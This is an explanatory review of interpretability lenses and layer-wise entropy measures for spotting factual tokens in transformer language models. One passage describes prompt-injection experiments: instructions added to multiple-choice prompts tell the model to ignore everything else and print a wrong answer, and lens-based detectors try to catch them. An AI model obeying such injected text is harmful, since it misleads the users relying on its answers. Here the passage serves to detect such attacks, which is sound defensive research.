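# Entropy across transformer layers as a sign of factual next tokens

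## How is a next-token prediction read from a middle layer?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. Nearly all such models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers to produce a prediction at the top. The calculation that turns the top layer's output into a prediction can also be applied to the output of lower layers, so researchers can follow a prediction as it forms. Some of them hold that the way these intermediate predictions change, or disagree with the final one, marks the tokens that need factual knowledge, such as names and dates, and that adjusting the final probabilities accordingly makes a model's answers true more often. A token that needs factual knowledge can still be wrong, as when a model gives 1987 as the year of an event that happened in 1986.

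### From text to probabilities

The model first splits its input into tokens. The division differs from one model to another: Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, note in describing a teaching tool for non-experts. Each token then becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and the layers refine that vector in turn. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward network transforms the vector at its own position. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it to what is already there, and the running sum at one position goes by the name of residual stream. With $h_\ell$ for the state after layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ for everything that layer adds,

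$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

After the last layer, $L$, the model rescales the state (the final normalisation) and multiplies it by an output matrix $W_U$, which much of the literature calls the unembedding matrix. The product contains one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, which runs from about 50,000 entries in some models to more than 250,000 in others. A function called softmax converts the logits $z$ into probabilities that sum to one:

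$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}.$$

A token whose logit is higher by 1 therefore gets about 2.7 times the probability. The result is the final distribution.

Choosing a token from the predicted probabilities is called decoding. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, while sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Neither method checks whether the text is true, so a fluent sentence can end in the wrong name. Such an output is a hallucination, which *TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) defines as text that is fluent but factually wrong or inconsistent with the context given to the model. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses the word more narrowly, for content that departs from facts in the model's training data. This narrower definition suits work on decoding, because changing how tokens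 are chosen can only bring out information already in the model's weights.

### The logit lens

Because each layer only adds to the state, the final state is any middle state plus all the updates still to come:

$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k(h_{k-1}).$$

Leave out the sum, apply the model's usual last step to what remains, and a next-token distribution comes out for layer $\ell$:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

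This method, called the logit lens, needs no training or labelled data. One run of the model gives the readings for all layers, and at $\ell = L$ the reading is the final distribution. Some presentations omit the normalisation from the formula. When the method works, it does so because every layer adds its update in the same space that the output matrix acts on. An update in the direction for "Paris" raises the score of "Paris" whether it comes from layer 12 or layer 30. Chuang and colleagues add that the residual connections let the states change gradually, so a state some way below the top still resembles the output matrix's usual input.

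The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 with an analysis of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) summarizes that analysis as showing that the distributions converged roughly steadily on the final answer from layer to layer. The idea of predicting from a middle layer is older. It was used for early exit, in which a network skips its remaining layers once it has an answer for an easy input, to save computation. Chuang and colleagues trace early exit to Teerapittayanon and colleagues (2016) and Elbayad and colleagues (2020), and credit Kao and colleagues (2020) with showing that the output step can work on middle layers without special training. Nostalgebraist's contribution was to use the predictions to look inside an ordinary trained model.

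Researchers usually arrange the readings in a grid, with a row for each position in the text and a column for each layer. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the layer 20 state at "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower gives "France" as the top token and "Paris" as the third. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses a stylised example to show how a token's rank can change with depth. In a twelve-layer model reading the sequence A B C A B, the token C enters the top 20 at layer 6 and ranks first by the last layer.

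### Where the raw reading misleads

A transformer's training objective depends only on the final distribution, so its middle states don't have to make sense when decoded with the output matrix. The logit lens's readings look sensible on GPT-2, but it recovers little from the GPT-Neo family, and Belrose and colleagues found similar trouble with BLOOM and OPT 125M. In more than half the layers of those two models, the top token was often the one the model had just read rather than a plausible continuation.

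Logit lens readings can be biased even when they look sensible. Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over a large body of text, once using the logit lens and once using the final layer. The averages would match if the lens were unbiased, but on GPT-Neo-2.7B they differed by about 4 to 5 bits at most layers, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. By comparison, the divergence between the final distributions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models from the same family that differ about 75-fold in size, was 0.0068 bits. So when a token's probability rises between layer 15 and layer 25, part of the rise may come from the lens systematically underestimating that token at earlier layers.

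The logit lens may misread a middle layer for several reasons. The later updates it leaves out do not average to zero, so later layers may add a constant that the output matrix relies on. A few coordinates of the state also take extreme values, and this varies from layer to layer. Even without those coordinates, the distribution of the states drifts with depth, and it often changes sharply at the final layer.

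More recent work reports the same weakness at middle layers, which *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) calls well documented. In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration of Zero-Shot LLM Fake-News Detectors* (2026), the models had to answer A or B, but the top token at middle layers was often an ordinary word, so the analysis relies mainly on the upper layers. A model can already have the answer in another form even when the reading at layer 20 is flat or wandering. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) examines models that have to count items in a prompt. A probe, which is a small model trained to predict a property from the hidden state, recovered the count almost perfectly ($R^2$ = 0.997). The logit lens, applied to the same states, gave the right number at most 23.4% of the time. Those states were averages over the listed items,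 which never occur in a run of the model, but the lens still peaked at only 41.6% at the position where the model generates its answer. The directions that encode the count were nearly perpendicular to the output matrix's directions for number tokens.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues proposed a correction. For each layer they train a translator, a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$, that maps the state into the form the output step expects:

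$$p^{\text{tuned}}_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big).$$

Each layer's translator is an affine map, with a matrix that corrects for the drift between layers and a vector that approximates the average of the missing updates. The language model stays frozen, and the translators start as the identity, so they initially give the same readings as the logit lens. Training minimises the KL divergence between each layer's reading and the model's final distribution. It uses no labels for which answers are true, which keeps the translators from learning facts that the model lacks. Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of translators took under an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors.

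The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a distribution predicts the actual next token, was lower at every depth across the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, and it varied less between separately trained models. The researchers also measured the difference between the lenses in two applications, both with Pythia 12B. In the first, they added an instruction to multiple-choice prompts to ignore everything else and print a wrong answer. They tested whether a standard outlier detector, fitted only on the layer-by-layer readings of clean prompts, could detect these attacks. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the second, they correlated the number of layers after which the top token stops changing with how late in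 training the model settled on its answer to the same example.

| Task | Attack detection, tuned lens (AUROC) | Attack detection, logit lens (AUROC) | Depth and training time, tuned lens (rank correlation) | Depth and training time, logit lens (rank correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.577 | 0.500 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.547 | 0.485 |
| MNLI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.395 | 0.435 |
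| QNLI | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.409 | −0.099 |
| QQP | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.585 | −0.340 |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.530 | 0.505 |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.555 | 0.292 |

The gain is large on some tasks and absent or reversed on others. The tuned lens gave the higher correlation on eight of the eleven tasks in the depth experiment. The attack results are also weaker evidence for lenses in general than they seem, because a detector that used one middle layer's raw state, without converting it into a prediction over the vocabulary, matched or beat the tuned lens on all but one task.

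For several years, the size of the translators limited the method, because each layer needs a full matrix that grows with the square of the model's width. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) reports that no one had previously applied trained lenses to models above 20 billion parameters. Pettyjohn and colleagues restricted each translator to a small correction of the identity, which let them fit 482 lenses to the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.3. On that model, the trained lenses detected injected instructions with an AUROC of 0.80 on ARC-Easy and 0.67 on SciQ, compared with 0.68 and 0.56 for the logit lens. Trained lenses are still less accurate in early layers. On GPT-2 Small, their average KL divergence from the final distribution was about 1.02 over the first four layers and 0.04 at the last.

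### What a reading can support

The tuned lens can obscure how a prediction develops. It is trained at every layer to match the model's final distribution, so it pulls each reading towards the end result. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) observed that tuned lenses can skip intermediate steps that the model does go through. A prediction may therefore appear to settle at an earlier layer under a tuned lens than under the raw one, and neither layer can simply be taken as the one where the prediction settles in the model.

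Gurnee and colleagues offer a third method, the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change to a middle state alters the final state, averages this effect over many prompts, and passes the middle state through the average before applying the output matrix. The result estimates which tokens the state inclines the model to produce now or later, which differs from a next-token prediction. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens was informative from roughly 38% to 92% of the model's depth. Its results were noise before that range and nearly matched the model's output after it.

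How much the choice of lens matters seems to depend on the task. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) swapped a tuned lens for the logit lens on 100 held-out yes-or-no prompts and found no sign of a significant effect on its results, though the check used only one training seed and a sparse selection of layers. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) runs a similar control with translators that only rescale and shift each coordinate. Many studies have no such control. For example, Chuang and colleagues apply the output matrix directly to the middle layers. Any error in the lens's readings carries over to the quantities researchers compute from them: layer entropy, layer divergence and cross-layer entropy.

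A token that a lens shows at some layer did not necessarily help to produce the answer. The lens shows what the output matrix can recover from a state, and later layers may overwrite that information or never use it. There is good evidence that the tuned lens picks up features the model uses. When Belrose and colleagues erased the directions on which the lens depended most from the middle states of Pythia 410M, they found that directions that mattered more to the lens also tended to matter more to the model's output (rank correlation 0.89 at layer 18). This does not show that a particular token in the reading contributed to the answer. When Pettyjohn and colleagues looked for toxic language in an 8-billion-parameter model, the types of component in which the lens showed most toxicity tended to be those where intervention reduced it least (rank correlation −0.43). Barez and colleagues accordingly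 class both lenses as correlational.

### The tests

Claims about factual decoding rest largely on a few question sets. The most common is TruthfulQA, by Lin and colleagues (2022), which has 817 questions chosen because popular misconceptions could lead to a false answer. In the multiple-choice form, one of two, the tester doesn't have the model generate an answer but computes the probability it gives to each of several true and false reference answers. MC1 is the share of questions on which the best true answer scores higher than every false one. MC2 is the share of the total probability given to the true answers, and MC3 is the average fraction of true answers that score higher than every false one. MC1 and MC3 depend only on the order of the scores, but MC2 also depends on their size, so a method that stretches or flattens the scores can change MC2 without changing which answer ranks first.

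In the open-ended form, the model writes its own answer, which Chuang and colleagues grade with a fine-tuned version of GPT-3. %Truth is the share of answers judged true, and %Info is the share judged informative. A refusal such as "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative, so the refusal rate and the share of answers judged both true and informative should be reported too. With ordinary decoding, the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 62.5% on truth in their experiments, and the 7-billion-parameter one scored 30.4%. Most of that gap came from refusals, since the larger model refused 38.1% of the time and the smaller one 2.9%. The shares of answers judged both true and informative were much closer, at 31.7% and 26.9%.

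FACTOR, by Muhlgay and colleagues (2023), tests longer text. Given a passage from the news or Wikipedia, the model has to assign the true continuation a higher probability than altered, false versions of it. TriviaQA and Natural Questions ask for short answers. TriviaQA uses quiz questions, and Natural Questions uses queries people typed into Google Search. Graders compare each answer with a reference, so a correct answer in unexpected wording can be marked wrong. Yang and colleagues instead use TriviaQA to test detection, reporting a detector's AUROC for distinguishing supported from hallucinated answers in a balanced set.

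## What do entropy and disagreement across layers measure?

For a model with 32 layers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the logit lens gives about a million probabilities each time the model predicts a token. Work on factual decoding summarizes them in a few quantities. Layer entropy measures how widely one layer spreads its probability over the vocabulary. Layer divergence measures how far one layer's distribution is from the final layer's. Cross-layer entropy measures how unevenly a single candidate token's probability is spread across the layers. The shared word "entropy" is misleading, because layer entropy sums over tokens and cross-layer entropy sums over layers.

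### Layer entropy and layer divergence

Layer entropy is the Shannon entropy of the distribution that the lens reads at layer $\ell$:

$$H_\ell = -\sum_{v} p_\ell(v)\ln p_\ell(v).$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the result is one number per layer. It is zero when a single token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits, and the maximum for 32,000 tokens is 10.4 nats. Yang and colleagues' detector, TriLens, computes it at three places in every layer: the residual stream, the attention output and the feed-forward output.

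The entropy at a layer roughly indicates how many tokens are likely candidates. Ali, Caso and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Entropy-Lens* on four Llama and Gemma models. At each layer, they found the smallest set of tokens that together held 60% of the probability, then compared changes in the size of that set with changes in entropy. The rank correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.88. However, entropy does not show which tokens are likely. If the probabilities of "1986" and "1987" are swapped, the entropy stays the same. Ali and colleagues consider this an advantage because a vocabulary has no natural order, but it also means that a layer strongly favouring the wrong year can have the same entropy as one strongly favouring the right year.

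Layer divergence compares a layer with the end of the model. Chuang and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, write in terms of entropies:

$$D_\ell = H\!\left(\frac{p_\ell+p_L}{2}\right)-\frac{1}{2}H(p_\ell)-\frac{1}{2}H(p_L).$$

Here $H$ is again the entropy over the vocabulary. The formula takes the entropy of the average of the two distributions and subtracts the average of their separate entropies. Like entropy, the result is one number per layer. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and reaches its maximum, $\ln 2$ or 0.693 nats, if they have no token in common.

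Neither a layer's entropy nor the Jensen–Shannon divergence between layers determines the other. Suppose that only "1986" and "1987" are possible, and that a middle layer gives them probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) while the final layer gives (0.1, 0.9). Both distributions have an entropy of 0.325 nats, so a plot of layer entropy shows no change between the two layers. Their average, (0.5, 0.5), has an entropy of 0.693 nats, so the divergence is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats, more than half the maximum. Now suppose that a middle layer gives one token all the probability, while the final layer gives it 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly over 32,000 others. The entropy rises from 0 to 1.36 nats, but the divergence is only 0.036 nats. If the divergence is zero, however, the distributions are identical and their entropies must be equal.

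Das, Jin and colleagues (2024) found in *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models* that entropy changed faster, relative to its level, in the upper layers of LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA than on two other question sets. They inferred that the model keeps changing its predictions in those layers. A change in entropy cannot establish this, because the same token may remain the most probable throughout while its lead over other tokens grows or shrinks.

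The two quantities can also behave differently on real data. Yang and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier to detect hallucinations either from their entropies or from layer divergences. On HaluEval, a collection of correct and hallucinated answers, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.914 with entropies and 0.762 with divergences. They attribute this gap to the middle layers having already converged on the final prediction, which left the divergence near zero whether or not the answer was correct. On TriviaQA the gap was much smaller, with 0.886 for entropies and 0.868 for divergences. The comparison favours entropy somewhat, because the entropies came from three places in each layer and the divergences from one.

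Researchers often summarize these divergences by the layer at which a prediction settles. Chen and colleagues take the first layer where the divergence falls to 0.5 or below, and they count a token as "deep-thinking" if that layer is in roughly the last 15% of the model. *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) also requires the divergence to stay below its threshold at every later layer. If a prediction comes close to the final one at layer 12, moves away, and returns for good at layer 28, it settles at layer 12 under the first rule and at layer 28 under the stricter one. Studies that use different rules may therefore count different tokens as late-settling.

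### Cross-layer entropy

Layer entropy and layer divergence describe a whole distribution, so neither can rank the candidates for the next token. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models*, introduced a quantity that can. They choose a set $S$ of layers from the middle of the model upwards and divide a candidate's probability at each of these layers by its total over all of them:

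$$q_\ell(v)=\frac{p_\ell(v)}{\sum_{k\in S}p_k(v)}.$$

The cross-layer entropy is the entropy of these shares:

$$E(v)=-\sum_{\ell\in S}q_\ell(v)\ln q_\ell(v).$$

This sum runs over layers and gives one number per candidate token. Wu and colleagues print the formula without a minus sign, but they describe a low value as a sharp concentration, which is correct only if the minus sign is included. Their decoding method, END, multiplies each candidate's final probability by a factor that grows as the cross-layer entropy falls. A related method, in *In-Context Sharpness as Alerts* (2024), uses entropy over the tokens of the prompt instead of over layers.

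The word "entropy" usually suggests uncertainty, but the layers are not alternative outcomes, one of which will happen. Cross-layer entropy only measures how evenly a candidate's probability falls over them. Three candidates and four layers are enough to show how it behaves:

| Candidate | Probability at the four layers | Share of the candidate's total | Cross-layer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30, 0.35, 0.38, 0.40 | 0.210, 0.245, 0.266, 0.280 | 1.38 |
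| B | 0.001, 0.01, 0.10, 0.35 | 0.002, 0.022, 0.217, 0.759 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.0005, 0.005, 0.05, 0.175 | 0.002, 0.022, 0.217, 0.759 | 0.64 |

Candidate A's total is spread almost evenly over the four layers, so its entropy is close to the maximum of $\ln 4 = 1.39$. Most of candidate B's total comes from the last layer, and B's entropy is 0.64, the same as for an even spread over about 1.9 layers.

C has half of B's probability at every layer but the same cross-layer entropy, because the division cancels any constant factor. Wu and colleagues normalise so that they can compare trends between candidates whose probabilities differ in size. But a token with a millionth of B's probability at every layer would also score 0.64. This is one reason for the plausibility filter, which restricts the adjustment to tokens with at least a set fraction of the top token's final probability. The filter doesn't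 separate B from C, because both are plausible.

Real curves can differ in this way. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, used the tuned lens to follow the chosen answer's probability in five models on 11 multiple-choice datasets. On average, the probabilities of correct and incorrect choices rose sharply at the same layers, but those of incorrect choices then stayed lower. If one curve is a scaled-down copy of the other, both have the same cross-layer entropy. B's END score would still be twice C's because END includes the final probability, but the entropy factor would not contribute to that difference.

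The order of the layers has no effect either. A candidate with B's values in reverse, falling from 0.35 to 0.001, also scores 0.64. The formula measures concentration, and a fall or a brief peak in the middle can be as concentrated as a rise, although Wu and colleagues say that the quantity captures a candidate's growing trend. Ignoring the order could occasionally help. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2024) describes cases where the correct answer gains probability in the middle layers and later layers suppress it. Such an answer could have a low cross-layer entropy, but the plausibility filter would remove it if its final probability had fallen far enough.

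Moderate growth in a candidate's probability barely lowers its cross-layer entropy. A candidate that doubles from 0.20 at the first two layers to 0.40 at the last two has an entropy of 1.33 nats, close to the 1.39 of a constant one. The maximum also depends on the number of layers in the set, rising from 1.39 nats for four layers to 2.77 for sixteen. A value of 1.3 is therefore high for four layers but low for sixteen, and values from different sets of layers are not directly comparable.

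### Two meanings of "factual"

Writers on decoding use "factual token" in two senses. A knowledge-bearing token, such as a name, date or place, is one whose prediction needs factual knowledge, whether or not the token is correct. A true token is one that makes the statement correct. If a sentence gives the year of a 1986 event as "1987", that token is knowledge-bearing but not true. A true token can also be an ordinary word, such as "Yes" in reply to "Did humans land on the moon in 1969?"

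Whether a token requires knowledge depends on the context as well as the word. Chuang and colleagues found that "Nobel Prize" behaved like a function word when the model was copying it from the question. The model doesn't need to recall a name that is already in the question. A list of proper nouns therefore only approximates the set of tokens that require knowledge.

Wu and colleagues conflate the two senses. They link low cross-layer entropy to both "factual knowledge and answer correctness", but their examples mainly concern knowledge. When Llama-2-7B produced "Sun", the start of "Sun Yat-sen", the candidates "Li", "Ma", "Lin", "Dr", "Sun" and "Chen" all rose sharply in the upper layers. Wu and colleagues count all six as factual tokens, though most of them would begin the wrong name. In another example, END promotes "London" over "Beijing", which they say requires less factual knowledge.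 Both are capital cities, and which one is right depends on the question. Wu and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that they have no clear definition of a factual token.

Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured how much a token's log-probability drops when the feed-forward outputs of a span of seven layers are set to zero. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the drop was large for names, numbers and answers and near zero for function words. Unusually large drops were more common on hallucinated tokens than on others. Their decoding method therefore penalises candidates with a very high estimated drop and rewards those in a middle band. This drop is a different quantity from cross-layer entropy, so the result does not refute Wu and colleagues, but it does show that promoting the tokens that seem to draw most on stored knowledge may promote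 some errors too.

Comparing true and false tokens can also confuse the two senses. Function words are rarely hallucinated, so non-hallucinated tokens will include more of them than hallucinated tokens do, unless the researcher prevents it. A signal that detected only names would then appear to detect errors. Testing whether a signal tracks truth requires comparing true names with false names, or correct dates with incorrect ones.

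### What would count against each hypothesis

Arguments for factual decoding often combine three hypotheses:

- Late disagreement between layers marks a token that needs knowledge.
- Low layer entropy marks a correct answer.
- Low cross-layer entropy marks the candidate to prefer.

Each sign could appear without the others, but a single error can show all three. Suppose a prediction changes to the wrong year, "1987", only in the last few layers and ends with a probability of 0.95. The layer divergence stays high until late, while the final layer's entropy and the cross-layer entropy of "1987" are both low.

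Late disagreement between layers may be a sign that the next token depends on a stored fact. This hypothesis is based on an observation by Chuang and colleagues that layer divergence stayed high for names and dates but fell early for function words and copied tokens. It would fail if names settled no later than other words that are equally hard to predict, or if tokens that need no stored fact settled just as late. An example from Chen and colleagues points to the second problem. In an answer by GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the tokens after "+" and "=" settled late, as did answer symbols such as "(D)". Chen and colleagues interpret late settling as a sign of reasoning effort. A sum requires more calculation than recall, so late disagreement may mark difficult predictions in general. *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* adds that late settling occurs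 on too many tokens to identify the important ones by itself.

Even if the hypothesis is right, it concerns the kind of token, not whether the token is true. The evidence on whether late-settling tokens are associated with correct answers is mixed. Across eight model variants and four mathematics and science benchmarks, Chen and colleagues found that responses with a larger share of these tokens tended to be more accurate, with an average correlation of 0.687. However, each correlation was calculated from only five groups of responses, and one correlation was −0.657. Kim and colleagues found a weak tendency in the other direction on multiple-choice questions, where the model's final choice usually took the lead for good at a slightly later layer when it was wrong.

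Wrong answers with entropy as low as that of right ones would be evidence against treating low entropy across layers as a sign of correctness. Correct answers with high entropy would also be evidence against it, and they are plausible because several acceptable wordings can split the probability between them. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) notes that models produce confident falsehoods with low entropy. Models trained to decline unanswerable questions also produce low-entropy refusals, according to the paper, and their entropy does not distinguish them from confident correct answers.

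Models make some confident errors on questions they can answer correctly. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) checked that a model consistently answered a question correctly when asked directly, then looked for equivalent prompts that led it to a wrong answer. Between 9% and 43% of these errors came with high certainty. They measured certainty at the model's output, so the middle layers may have been less certain. Das and colleagues offer limited evidence on this point. In a sample of 100 prompts, entropy fluctuated less in the upper layers on TruthfulQA than on TriviaQA or Natural Questions, and they took this to mean that those layers are confident but wrong.

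The hypothesis also has to specify a layer. Ali and colleagues found that entropy in Llama models starts low, stays high through a long middle stretch and falls again at the end, whereas in GPT models it starts high and falls gradually. Low entropy in the early layers of a Llama model is therefore a trait of the model family and weak evidence about whether the answer is correct. A detector trained on the entropies of all layers, such as that of Yang and colleagues, does not test the hypothesis directly, because it can use any pattern that separates correct from incorrect answers, including higher entropy for correct answers at some layers.

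Low cross-layer entropy would not help identify the true candidate if false candidates of the same kind scored as low at the same step. *Towards Understanding How Knowledge Evolves in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports something close to this for LLaVA-1.5, a model that describes images. Around layer 20, the probabilities of the token the model eventually chose and of competing tokens all jumped, and the chosen token gained its advantage only after the jump. If competing tokens rise in the same way, the shape of the rise gives no reason to prefer one of them.

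The result may depend on the lens. Jiang and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B-chat for the same fact in different wordings and compared the wordings that produced a right answer with those that produced a wrong one. Under the logit lens, correct tokens appeared at around layer 20 of 32 and remained, while wrong tokens appeared only in the last two layers. A probability confined to two layers has a cross-layer entropy of at most 0.69 nats, while one spread evenly over the last twelve has an entropy of 2.48. Wrong tokens would therefore tend to have lower entropy than correct ones, whereas the hypothesis predicts higher. Under the tuned lens, the wrong tokens were present from early layers and the correct ones rose later, which fits the hypothesis better. END applies the output step directly to the middle layers, as the logit lens does.

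These curves are averages over different prompts, not over rival candidates at one step. They also mix different kinds of token. When Jiang and colleagues sorted about 200 of the errors by hand, only a little over half were wrong entities, and the rest were expressions of uncertainty or irrelevant text. For instance, the wrong answer about Isaac Barrow's profession began with "not" because the model replied that the matter was not clear.

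The hypothesis would also lose its practical value if cross-layer entropy added no information about truth to what the final probability already provides. Wu and colleagues observe that candidates with a high final probability usually have low cross-layer entropy as well, so low entropy on a correct token that already has a high probability is not independent evidence. A fair test would take a true and a false candidate of the same kind, with similar final probabilities, and check which has the lower cross-layer entropy. The design in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) could serve as a starting point. Each query has exactly one correct and one incorrect continuation, both a single token long, and the measurements cover every layer.

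## Do predictions of names and dates settle later than those of other words?

Names settle later than function words such as "the" and "of" in the models researchers have examined. It is much less clear that names settle later than other words that are equally rare and hard to predict.

### The Nobel Prize example

The hypothesis began with one answer from LLaMA-7B, a model with 32 layers. Chuang and colleagues asked it who the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize was, and in which year, and it correctly named Wole Soyinka and 1986. For each token of the answer, they computed the layer divergence at every even-numbered layer, starting with layer 0, the word embedding that enters the first layer. They plotted the values as a heat map.

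The divergence was still very high in the upper layers for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986". It became very small from the middle layers on for "was", "the", "to" and "in", and for the copied phrases "first Nigerian" and "Nobel Prize". Chuang and colleagues concluded that the model was still changing its predictions for the name and the year in the last few layers, and was potentially adding factual knowledge there. The heat map supports the first part but not the second, because a divergence does not show what caused the change.

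LLaMA's tokeniser splits numbers into single digits, so the model makes four predictions to produce "1986". The last two digits require most of the knowledge needed to get the year right, so a claim about dates covers tokens that need very different amounts of knowledge.

### The check on named entities

To test the pattern on more text, Chuang and colleagues used the validation set of CoNLL-2003, about 3,250 examples with labels for named entities. For each token, they recorded which even-numbered layer diverged most from the final layer. The table groups their results by depth.

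| Layer farthest from the final one | Entity tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (word embedding) | 35.6% | 75.6% |
| 2 to 18 | 5.1% | 2.4% |
| 20 to 28 | 33.9% | 9.1% |
| 30 | 25.4% | 13.0% |

The farthest layer was layer 20 or higher for about 59% of entity tokens and 22% of other tokens. This large difference is in the direction the heat map suggested, but the figures don't measure how far away that layer was or when the prediction settled. For example, a token whose divergence falls steadily and reaches zero only at the last layer settles very late, but it counts in the first row because layer 0 is farthest.

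The choice of farthest layer can also depend on tiny differences, because the Jensen–Shannon divergence has a maximum of 0.6931 nats. Suppose the final distribution gives all its probability to one of 32,000 tokens. A layer that spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary has a divergence of 0.6930 nats, while a layer that gives all its probability to a wrong token has a divergence of 0.6931. An upper layer that confidently predicts the wrong token would then be farther from the final layer than an embedding layer that contains no prediction, by less than 0.0002 nats. The average divergence at each layer, for entities and for other tokens, would have been more informative.

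Another problem is that Chuang and colleagues fed the model the existing sentences (teacher forcing) and sorted its predictions by the token that actually came next. After "The match was won by", the model may predict "the" where the sentence has a surname, and that prediction counts as an entity token. The opposite error occurs when the model predicts a name and the sentence continues with an ordinary word. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge this noise and say that labelling the model's own output by hand would be more accurate but expensive. If the errors are random, they make the two columns more alike, so the real difference is larger than the one in the table.

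Teacher forcing also brings in many names that the model could not have recalled. Nothing in "The match was won by" determines the winner, so the model spreads its probability over many names. The entity column therefore mixes recalled facts with uncertain guesses. It also does not test the claim about dates, because the CoNLL-2003 labels cover people, organisations, places and miscellaneous names.

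### Which candidates change

Wu and colleagues repeated the heat map for one sentence from Llama-2-7B, using KL divergence. The predictions for "Sun Yat-sen", "Chinese Revolution" and "1911" kept changing in the upper layers, while most others were stable. The researchers then looked at the individual candidates at the step that produced "Sun". Six candidates, most of them wrong, rose sharply at different layers and rates, while other candidates rose more gently. Wu and colleagues inferred that factual candidates cause the late changes in the overall distribution.

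Wrong names such as "Li" and "Chen" also rose, which is hard to explain if the rise came from recalling who the person was. A simpler explanation is that the upper layers were determining what kind of word should come next, in this case probably the start of a Chinese name. That requires some knowledge, but not knowledge specific to Sun Yat-sen.

There is also very little evidence. The heat maps cover one answer from LLaMA-7B and one sentence from Llama-2-7B, and the observation about individual candidates comes from a single step in that sentence. The only larger sample is CoNLL-2003, and the result from it concerns whole distributions rather than individual candidates.

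### How a model recalls a fact

Studies of factual recall give a reason to expect predictions of names to settle late. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tested which internal states of GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) help it recall facts. They first ran a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved every state. In a second run, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model usually failed to predict "Seattle". In further runs, they kept the noise but restored one saved state at a time, and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

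Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at the last token of the subject at layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. Most of that effect came from the feed-forward networks, whose contribution peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward networks in the middle layers recall properties of the subject while the model processes its name, and that attention in higher layers copies the information to the end of the prompt. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports a similar structure in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. In GPT-J, attention also had a strong effect in the earliest layers, probably because the model was assembling the subject's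 name from its tokens.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) examined the copying step. For both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, they took about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", followed by "Apple". They then blocked the last position from attending to chosen earlier positions over a window of neighbouring layers. Blocking attention to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt, which expresses the relation ("is owned by"), reduced it by 35% to 45%, and that effect peaked at earlier layers.

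Their results suggest three steps:

1. The early feed-forward networks enrich the state at the subject's last token with many related attributes.
2. Information about the relation reaches the last position.
3. Attention in the upper layers extracts the attribute that fits the relation.

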